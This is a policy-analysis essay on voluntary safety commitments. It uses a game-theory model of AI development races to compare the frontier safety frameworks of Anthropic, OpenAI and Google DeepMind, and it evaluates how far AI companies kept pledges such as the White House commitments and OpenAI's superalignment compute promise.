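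After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up a stricter program, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assesses its members' plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice chosen to pass its assessment to the government regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Operators therefore had a reason to take the institute's private criticism seriously, since it had the expertise to recognise a breach and the regulator could stop them from earning money.

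This is the standard example of industry self-regulation that worked, but nobody can measure how well it worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in a concentrated industry, nearly all the firms usually join such a program at the same time, which leaves no similar outsiders for comparison. The shutdown is good evidence that the threat was real, but weaker evidence that the program prevented accidents that government inspectors would have missed.

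The chemical association would have struggled to copy this arrangement alone, because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. It also had less reason to try than fishermen who agree to limit their catch. Fishermen suffer directly if the fish run out, and researchers have documented many cases of such groups regulating themselves successfully. Chemical companies were protecting what King and Lenox call a "reputational commons", a good name they all share. An association can protect that name by improving the public's impression of its members without improving their plants.

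### Restraint when rivals benefit

A shared reputation creates a collective-action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them behaved well but each would prefer to leave the effort to the others. Suppose that one company's restraint costs it *c* and is worth *G* to the whole industry, of which the company receives a share *k*. If it considers only its own interest, it will restrain itself when

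*k* × *G* > *c*.

Suppose the restraint costs a company 10 and is worth 40 to the industry. A company that receives a tenth of the benefit gets 4 and will not act, while one that receives 30 percent gets 12 and will act even if no other company does. King and Lenox think Du Pont was large enough to benefit from joining Responsible Care whatever other companies did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical study by Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of firms cut their pollution to keep a program credible, even though the rest contribute nothing.

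Unilateral restraint can therefore be rational for a large company, but this calculation leaves out the risk that rivals will use the delay to overtake it. In a race for a large prize, a company that holds back alone may lose the prize, so it may decide against restraint even if it would receive most of the shared benefit.

### A race in which rivals can pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which two developers race to complete a technology that takes 100 steps to build. In each round, a safe developer spends 1 unit on precautions and advances 1 step. An unsafe developer spends nothing on precautions and advances faster, here 1.5 steps. The two share a market worth 4 units per round in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000, which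 they split if they finish together. But an unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

Suppose that the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If both developers are safe, each receives half the prize, or 50 units per step, plus 2 from the market and minus 1 for precautions, which makes 51. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time. That is worth about 152 per step with the market income included, but the developer has only a 40 percent chance of keeping it, so the average is 61. The same calculation for the other combinations gives these average payoffs per step:

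| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Developer is safe** | 51 | 1 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

A developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, yet both do worse when both are unsafe than when both are safe. In the model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so unsafe development spreads.

This conflict arises only at intermediate levels of risk. Let *s* be the speed of an unsafe developer and *r* the risk of disaster. If the prize is large enough for the other payoffs to be negligible, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when

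(1 − *r*) × *s* > 1, or in other words when *r* < 1 − 1/*s*.

At a speed of 1.5, that means a risk below 33 percent. If the risk is 10 percent, two unsafe developers receive 69 each instead of 51, and their haste counts as useful innovation in the model. When *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78 percent at this speed, being unsafe leads to such large expected losses that safe development spreads without any rules. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers need some outside reason to be safe.

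A blanket rule punishes every unsafe developer by slowing it down. This makes development safer when the risk is intermediate, but a strong punishment also suppresses unsafe development when the risk is low, where both developers would have gained from it. A regulator who knew the risk could punish only when it was high enough to justify it. With a new technology, the regulator may not know the risk until many people are already using it.

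Pledging is one way around this problem. Before the race, each developer can offer to act safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both offer. The rival or an outside institution then penalizes a developer who pledged and acts unsafely, but not one who refused to pledge.

In the model, a pledge protects a cautious developer from having to hold back alone. At a risk of 60 percent, two developers who keep their pledges receive 51 each, less any small cost of making the agreement. If one refuses to pledge, the other also becomes unsafe in the main version of the model. Both then receive 31, so the developer that refused no longer gets 61 by exploiting a willing rival.

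It also creates an opportunity to cheat. A developer who pledges, is unsafe anyway and escapes punishment still gets 61. Han and colleagues therefore let a developer who has kept the pledge punish a cheater, although doing so also slows the punisher. In one of their examples, the cheater slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is now ahead. In another, punishing slows the punisher by a full unit, to a standstill, and some cheaters survive in the population.

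At intermediate risk, where developers would otherwise race unsafely and all end up worse off, pledging produces more safety than having no rules. It beats blanket rules mainly at low risk, where developers who refuse to pledge remain free to move fast. It can also beat them at intermediate risk when punishment is weak, because developers then have a reason beyond the penalty to make the agreement. At very high risk, pledging adds little because developers act safely anyway. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the punishment. Halving the institution's penalty makes blanket rules less stifling at low risk but also makes pledges less effective at intermediate risk.

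### What the race model takes for granted

The result depends most on enforcement. The model assumes that everyone can tell whether a developer has broken a pledge, and that somebody is able and willing to impose a penalty that changes the race. Han and colleagues say that a voluntary approach needs such enforcement to work. Their pledge is closer to a smoker's deposit contract than to a corporate climate target, so the model is not evidence that pledges work when a company can quietly drop them.

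The model also includes only the effects on developers. A disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's gains but harms nobody else, which is why unsafe development with a 10 percent risk of disaster can count as good for society. If a disaster could also harm millions of other people, the range in which haste is desirable would shrink or disappear. The main advantage of pledges over blanket rules, that they leave developers free to take risks, would shrink with it.

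The number of competitors matters too. The researchers modeled pledges between two developers and left agreements among larger groups to future work. In their earlier model without pledges, adding competitors eliminated the high-risk range in which developers became safe on their own. Safety would then depend more on agreements, but a developer who pledged might also have to trust several rivals, and a single rival outside the agreement could undermine it.

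The model also treats developers as either always safe or always unsafe. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which reviews this line of work, acknowledges the simplification and suggests adding mixed and conditional strategies. A real company can shorten a test, reinterpret a threshold or take most but not all of the promised precautions, and its rivals may disagree about whether it has cheated.

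Han and colleagues propose that developers use legal contracts to make their pledges binding. Because competitors may be in different countries, they expect that an international institution would have to enforce the pledges. Competitors who tried to punish violations themselves could run into the same antitrust limits as the chemical companies.

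## What do the AI developers' pledges bind them to?

In Han and colleagues' model, everyone can see whether a developer has kept its pledge, and someone slows down any developer that hasn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published pledges of about twenty pages each, which set no penalty for a breach. They mainly commit the developers to testing their models, writing reports and following set procedures for making decisions. Few passages commit a developer to holding a model back, and the developer itself decides when those passages apply.

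### Six questions for a contract

Before signing a deposit contract, people would want to know what triggers the duty, what they must then do, who judges whether they have done it, what they lose if they haven't, how the terms can change, and which excuses count. The terms were clear for the Philippine smokers. If they failed the test, they lost their whole balance, even if they had changed their minds or had a good excuse.

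The table gives the answers for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026). These appear to be the versions in force in December 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI that might sabotage its developers, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
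| **Duty** | Maintain safeguards and publish risk reports; delay a model only in two situations that depend on rivals | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level before release |
| **Judge** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
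| **Loss on breach** | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| **Changes** | The board approves them | The chief executive or a delegate approves them | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review them |
| **Excuses** | A careless rival is close behind | A rival has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards | Rivals' models already pose a similar risk |

### When the duty begins

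A level of dangerous ability is much harder to measure than a savings goal of 5,000 pesos, which anyone can check. All three developers set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Google DeepMind's highest level requires AI that can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic's threshold requires either models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation.

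Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled pace would produce a gain of about 81-fold. In July 2026 the company clarified that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools have greatly sped up research but other causes have slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. To check whether a model has crossed it, an outsider would need Anthropic's own measurements of its progress and a theory of what caused that progress. Anthropic concedes that this threshold has been hard to turn into a working test.

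Anthropic's promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which it defines as those it concludes have crossed this threshold. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic must keep safeguards at least as strong as those it already uses, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but it has no duty to delay. The safeguards commitment is easier to check than a judgment about the pace of research.

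OpenAI's strictest duty is to halt further development if a model reaches a Critical level, until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI end the halt once it had described those safeguards and controls, even if it had not put them in place. Another passage partly closes this gap by requiring sufficient safeguards during development. Google DeepMind has no equivalent duty to halt. It requires adequate security before it develops a dangerous model further, but it requires safeguards against misuse only before an external release.

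### The company as its own referee

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

These rules had a serious test in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI may well have been right on both points. But, like a smoker reading his own urine test, it decided for itself that the duty applied, what the duty required and whether it had done enough.

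A company can also change who judges the risks without changing the text of its pledge. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is three sentences long and names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, judged that version an improvement overall but called this section "thin" and criticized the continued reliance on internal judgment.

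METR noted in an early comparison of the same three developers' policies that all three planned to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic has since gone furthest. It must commission an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission, can also demand a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company will ask them to publish their findings. However, they can only comment on the company's decision, and the policy lets Anthropic make it before they finish.

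Anthropic also promises to have an outsider check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. OpenAI will arrange outside tests if it thinks a model warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

### What a rival can excuse

Each developer makes allowance for less careful rivals. The biggest difference lies in what happens when nobody is sure what a rival is doing.

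OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place unless it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Even then, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only when it has good evidence about its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, it promises to wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It has not promised to wait if a careless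 competitor is close behind, or if it can't tell whether one is, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. It expects that it will often have too little information to be sure.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. Han and colleagues modeled the same problem, with a pledge that took effect only if both developers made it. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similar, but it lacks the penalty that made the pledge work in the model.

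Google DeepMind treats rivals as one consideration among several. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. This makes sense for a single release but can leave several developers stuck without safeguards. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent if all the strongest models have good safeguards, 5 percent if one model lacks them and 5.5 percent if two do. The first developer to drop its safeguards adds 4 percentage points of risk. The second adds only half a point and may call that acceptable. After that, either developer would reduce the risk by only half a point if it restored its safeguards alone, but the two together could reduce it by 4.5 points.

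OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival is a good defence against this trap, because two developers that both follow it cannot undercut each other. But OpenAI's advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether ordinary safeguards are enough, and the framework does not attach the same conditions to that judgment.

### Breaking the terms or rewriting them

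None of the three developers names anything it would forfeit if it broke its pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to investigate reported breaches and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but they don't say what that action might be. Google DeepMind reviews its own adherence at least once a year but doesn't say what would follow from a bad result.

Anthropic does the most to help expose breaches. Employees can report them anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. If a report proves correct and serious, however, Anthropic has to tell its board but can choose whether to tell the public.

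A developer can also avoid a breach by changing its pledge first. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it approves a change, but the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were clarifications, and some added duties, such as the outside reviews that the trust can demand. Anthropic logs its changes, so a determined reader can follow them. But a developer that can change its pledge before breaking it risks less by making it, as would a smoker who could rewrite a deposit contract on the day of the test.

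OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the update was still to come, although the company had determined eleven days earlier that Astra might be at that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI did not break a promise, since it had only stated an expectation, but a reader in 2025 could easily have relied on that expectation.

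The promises that a law enforces may differ from the ones people usually quote, because the two can appear in different documents. Anthropic deals with California's Senate Bill 53 in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* with its own risk tiers and procedure for changes.

### Promises made in company

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit look stricter. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, even if its rivals were careless.

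The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model exceeds them. A company can therefore move an inconvenient threshold without breaking its commitment. The easiest commitment to check was the one to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) called the commitments an important step towards common standards.

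The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 contain even fewer commitments that a company could break. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and confidential discussions followed, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks, published the ten principles on 4 December. As The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) summarizes them, AI should serve people and the environment, everyone should share fairly in its benefits, and humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

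It is unclear who has agreed to the AI principles launched at Buckingham Palace. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC and calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) says that people from these companies agreed to the principles, but that there is no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. Either way, the principles come closest to an announcement of good intentions. The launch guaranteed them an audience, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) presented them as a way to head off "existential risks", but the audience can't punish a breach because it has no way to recognise one.

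### Embarrassment as the stake

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, wrote in February 2026 that safety policies had only ever relied on companies' wish to avoid embarrassment, not on ironclad commitments. By then he worked at Anthropic, which rewrote its policy that month, so he had a reason to favor this reading. Still, his is the clearest account any of the designers has given of why a pledge without a penalty should work.

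Anthropic applies this theory in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that its policy requires it to publish. It calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its progress publicly. It hopes the roadmap will be a forcing function that pushes the company to finish work it might otherwise put off. Anthropic explains that safety work often needs several departments to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. This resembles the conflict between the farsighted planner and the myopic doer in Shefrin and Thaler's model.

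Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Neither goal required the company to give up a product. Making the goals public could plausibly have helped Anthropic meet them, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have done the work anyway.

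Embarrassment might be enough to make a company do this kind of work but not to make it pause. Suppose an acknowledged breach of any pledge would cost a company $50 million in lost goodwill. A risk report takes $2 million of staff time, and everyone would notice if it failed to appear, so the company publishes it. Holding back a finished model for two months would cost $1 billion. If there is only a one-in-four chance that outsiders would agree the company had broken its word, the expected loss of goodwill from releasing the model is $12.5 million, so the company releases it. It would do the same even if the breach were certain to be acknowledged, because it would lose only $50 million.

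The pledges meet some of the conditions for a reputational stake better than others. The duties that are easiest for outsiders to check are mostly the least demanding. Anthropic promises to publish risk reports every three to six months, and outsiders can see whether it does. They can't easily tell whether an argument for safety was "strong", whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" minimized a risk, or whether Google DeepMind was right to call a risk acceptable.

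People whose opinion matters to the company also have to be paying attention, because a company risks little embarrassment over a pledge that few people know about. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could object or resign if they thought the company was breaking its word. Before July 2026, its policy promised the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. Google DeepMind, by contrast, published version 3.1 of its framework without a press release, though it had issued one for every earlier version.

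The allowances for rivals give developers an excuse. If a company releases a risky model while a careless competitor is close behind, observers will find it hard to tell whether it was reckless or only trying to keep up. Embarrassment may also come late, because Anthropic can generally wait until its next risk report to disclose that it has departed from the safeguards it described. The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI do suit a reputational stake well in one respect, because they make the chief executive responsible for the final decision, so outsiders know whom to blame. Google DeepMind's framework does not name the person responsible.

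### Did the developers promise more than that?

Critics, including some former supporters of these policies, argue that the developers presented them as binding and that the public understood them that way.

Anthropic's own records support the critics. In October 2024 it wrote that a new version of its policy maintained its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That month it also published a list of cases in which it had fallen short of the policy's requirements, including finishing a round of tests three days late. A company that regarded its policy as loose guidance would hardly have reported a three-day delay. Anthropic also labelled its descriptions of planned safeguards "non-binding", which implies that the requirements were binding. And it concedes in the current policy that the previous one had committed it to keeping its own risks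 acceptable, whatever other developers did.

OpenAI's language has been less consistent. Its 2025 framework states flatly that "we won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards", and says that the public and governments should be able to trust the company to follow the policy. When Astra approached the Critical level in August 2026, OpenAI said it had created the framework to give itself "a guide" for tracking progress and planning its response.

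In the developers' defence, they never hid that they could change these texts. Anthropic says it always intended its policy to be a living document, and OpenAI uses the same phrase. A rule can bind a company while it stands, even if the company is free to repeal it. On that view, people were right that Anthropic had to follow its policy, but wrong if they thought it could not rewrite it. The texts specify who may approve a change but barely limit the reasons for one. Anthropic's main limit is that it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal in its roadmap simply because it has failed to reach it.

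The critics have the better case about what the earlier wording led people to expect, and those expectations matter even if no court would enforce them. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that people keep a promise because they know others are counting on it. If a developer now says that only the risk of embarrassment held it to its old promises, employees and governments have less reason to count on its new ones, so the developer has less to be embarrassed about if it breaks them.

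## How many of their promises have AI developers kept?

In the broadest count so far, public evidence showed that AI companies had kept about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023. The true share may be higher, because companies got no credit for promises they kept without publishing evidence. Individual cases suggest that the leading developers usually publish the documents they promise, though sometimes late. But OpenAI seems to have largely failed to meet its much costlier pledge of a fifth of its computing power.

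### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the Biden administration's eight *Voluntary AI Commitments* in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming) and to pay outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Other commitments covered labelling AI-generated images and sound and reporting what new models can and cannot do. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

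Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and asked whether a company's own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately made all 480 yes-or-no judgments and agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgment.

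Much of the difficulty came from vague wording. The companies had promised, for example, to work on "protecting children". Meta got credit for partnering with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

The average score was 52 percent. No company scored higher than OpenAI, at 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. Wang and colleagues presented a shorter version at a conference, with an average of 53 percent and scores 3 to 10 points lower for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so small gaps between the leaders mean little.

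The companies did best on labelling images and sound, averaging 92 percent. Many got full marks only because they make no image or audio models, but those that do still averaged about 84 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero and none getting full marks. The conference version also gives 22.9 percent for this commitment, which can't be right because eleven zeros and no full marks would limit the average to about 21 percent. Among the results the researchers single out, the next weakest was paying outsiders to report flaws, at 34 percent.

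### Silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues used only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. They acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and that a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. If nobody gets undeserved credit, then

score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises that the company documented.

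A score of 52 percent could mean that companies kept every promise and documented about half of them, or that they kept 65 percent and documented 80 percent of those. The figure for model weights is especially hard to interpret, since it could reflect poor security or the usual practice of keeping security details private.

The scores can also be too generous. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so a company could earn a point with a statement that an insider would have disputed. They did reject some claims that were inadequate as written. Salesforce, for instance, cited its scheme for rewarding people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

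### Grades from a campaigning institute

The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The institute's staff collected company documents, test results and press investigations up to 3 June 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

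The table gives the overall results, the grades for safety frameworks, and whether each company had signed the Seoul commitments and published the framework they require.

| Developer | Overall grade | Safety framework grade | Signed Seoul commitments | Framework published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
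| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed. They praised Meta's analysis of how its models could cause harm but found Meta weak on chemical and biological risks. Their main complaint about all the frameworks was that the thresholds are rarely numerical, so the public has little chance of judging whether a model has crossed one. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company has clear authority to act on them. They also marked down the leading developers for weakening their promises to pause.

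These grades reflect how safe the experts think each company's practices are, and only a few of the 37 indicators concern promises. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it has endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A company could therefore keep every promise it had made and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

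The statement seems to have had little effect on the grades. Z.ai was the only company whose chief executive had signed it, yet Z.ai got a D for information sharing, the area that includes the statement, while Anthropic got a B+. The institute's choice of experts may have mattered more. One of them runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel less worried about extreme risks might have given every company a higher grade, but there is less reason to think it would have ranked them differently.

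### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made a more expensive promise the same month it signed the White House commitments. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

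The team lasted less than a year. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

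An April 2026 New Yorker report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, cites four people who worked on or closely with the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. They put the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at 1 to 2 percent, short of what the company had promised. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest and worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained to the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

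These percentages are not directly comparable, because OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, while the New Yorker's sources gave a share of what it had while the team existed. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to count. Suppose the company had 100 chips in July 2023. On the strictest reading, it promised the use of 20 of them throughout the four years. On a looser reading, it promised 5 percent a year, or an average of 5 chips. If the company had since grown to 200 chips, 1 to 2 percent would be 2 to 4 chips, which is far below the strict promise but not very far below the loose one. OpenAI could also have meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, in which case nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

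Few people reading the announcement would have understood it that way. But OpenAI gave a percentage and a period without saying how much was due by when, and that ambiguity shows why a precise-looking number can be a poor target.

In July 2024, according to the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing power to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. NDTV (2024) reports that OpenAI replied with a promise to keep allocating 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then described the commitment as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither statement, as NDTV reported it, included the share that safety research had received so far.

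Altman's description is partly fair, since the original announcement said that many teams would contribute. But the announcement also said that the new work would add to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe. If OpenAI now counts those efforts toward the 20 percent, it has made the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI still got its point for advancing safety research in the White House study, because the researchers did not use press reports.

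The episode is also evidence against the idea that a public pledge can help a safety team win arguments inside a company. The pledge specified an amount of computing power, and managers still refused the team's requests. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to argue for the computing power, and he stopped working at the company after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. (One source said that the shortage had begun earlier.) Leike, who has since joined Anthropic, told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, OpenAI got much of the benefit from announcing the pledge, like the companies that improved their environmental scores by setting climate targets.

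### Google's late model card

Google's promise about documentation was much easier to keep. Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to publish a report, usually called a model card, for "all new significant model public releases", covering their safety tests and the model's limitations. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model. Within days people could use it for free, but Google did not publish a model card until 16 April, about three weeks after the release.

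Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. That happened in June, so by Google's standard the model card was two months early. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

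The White House text doesn't settle the matter, because it sets no deadline and doesn't define a public release, though it also makes no exception for experimental releases. The critics' reading is more natural, because a model that anyone can use carries the same risks whatever the company calls it. Still, Google published the card within weeks, and this is a much smaller failing than OpenAI's. The White House study could not have captured it, because its yes-or-no scoring didn't account for promptness.

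### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories did so, counting xAI, which published only a draft. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, but it missed that deadline without comment and published the finished framework in August 2025.

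The Future of Life Institute found that two other signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, still had not published a framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. By then, Z.ai's chief executive had signed the call to ban superintelligence, which required only a signature. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their policies into practice. The institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still putting theirs into practice. It can't independently verify what companies tell it, so outsiders know much more about which companies have published frameworks than about which follow them.

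### Cheap, visible promises

If companies mainly want to avoid embarrassment, they will probably keep promises that are easy to fulfill and check more often than those that are hard to fulfill or hard to check. The White House scores seem to fit this pattern. The table gives the results for seven of the 30 indicators.

| Promise | Companies with credit, out of 16 | How easily outsiders can check it |
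|---|---:|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 | Easily |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 | Easily |
| Say what a model should not be used for | 15 | Easily |
| Red-team for every listed kind of risk | 2 | Only if the company reports it |
| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 | Only if someone announces it |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 | Hardly at all |
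| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 | Easily |

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers counted silence as failure, so hidden promises were bound to score badly even if companies kept them. A fair test would need inspectors with access to the companies' internal work. The results are even weaker evidence about whether cost affects which promises companies keep, because nobody has measured what each promise costs and the hidden promises also tend to be the expensive ones.

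Comparing only the visible promises avoids part of the problem. Their record is mixed, so visibility alone evidently does not make companies keep a promise. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but these reports also serve as advertising, and Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage them. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, even though reward schemes have to be public to work. None got credit for helping citizens understand AI, though this may be partly because the researchers scored the training of students and workers separately.

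The three individual cases fit the expected pattern better. OpenAI's computing pledge was hidden and potentially worth more than a billion dollars, and the company seems to have fallen far short of it. Google's model card was easy to produce and visible, but it arrived late. Most Seoul signatories published a framework, which takes staff time but does not require a company to give up a product. These cases are well known partly because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often such promises fail. Eight signatories missed the Seoul deadline, which shows that even a promise that takes little effort can lapse. Some of the eight are little known outside their own countries, so few people were waiting for their documents.

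### What the companies would have done anyway

Even a perfect score would not show that a pledge had changed a company's behavior. A company that already intended to publish model cards would keep its promise to publish them, just as a smoker who was about to quit anyway would get his deposit back. The smoking trials had control groups to account for this, but the White House study had no control group because all 16 companies had signed.

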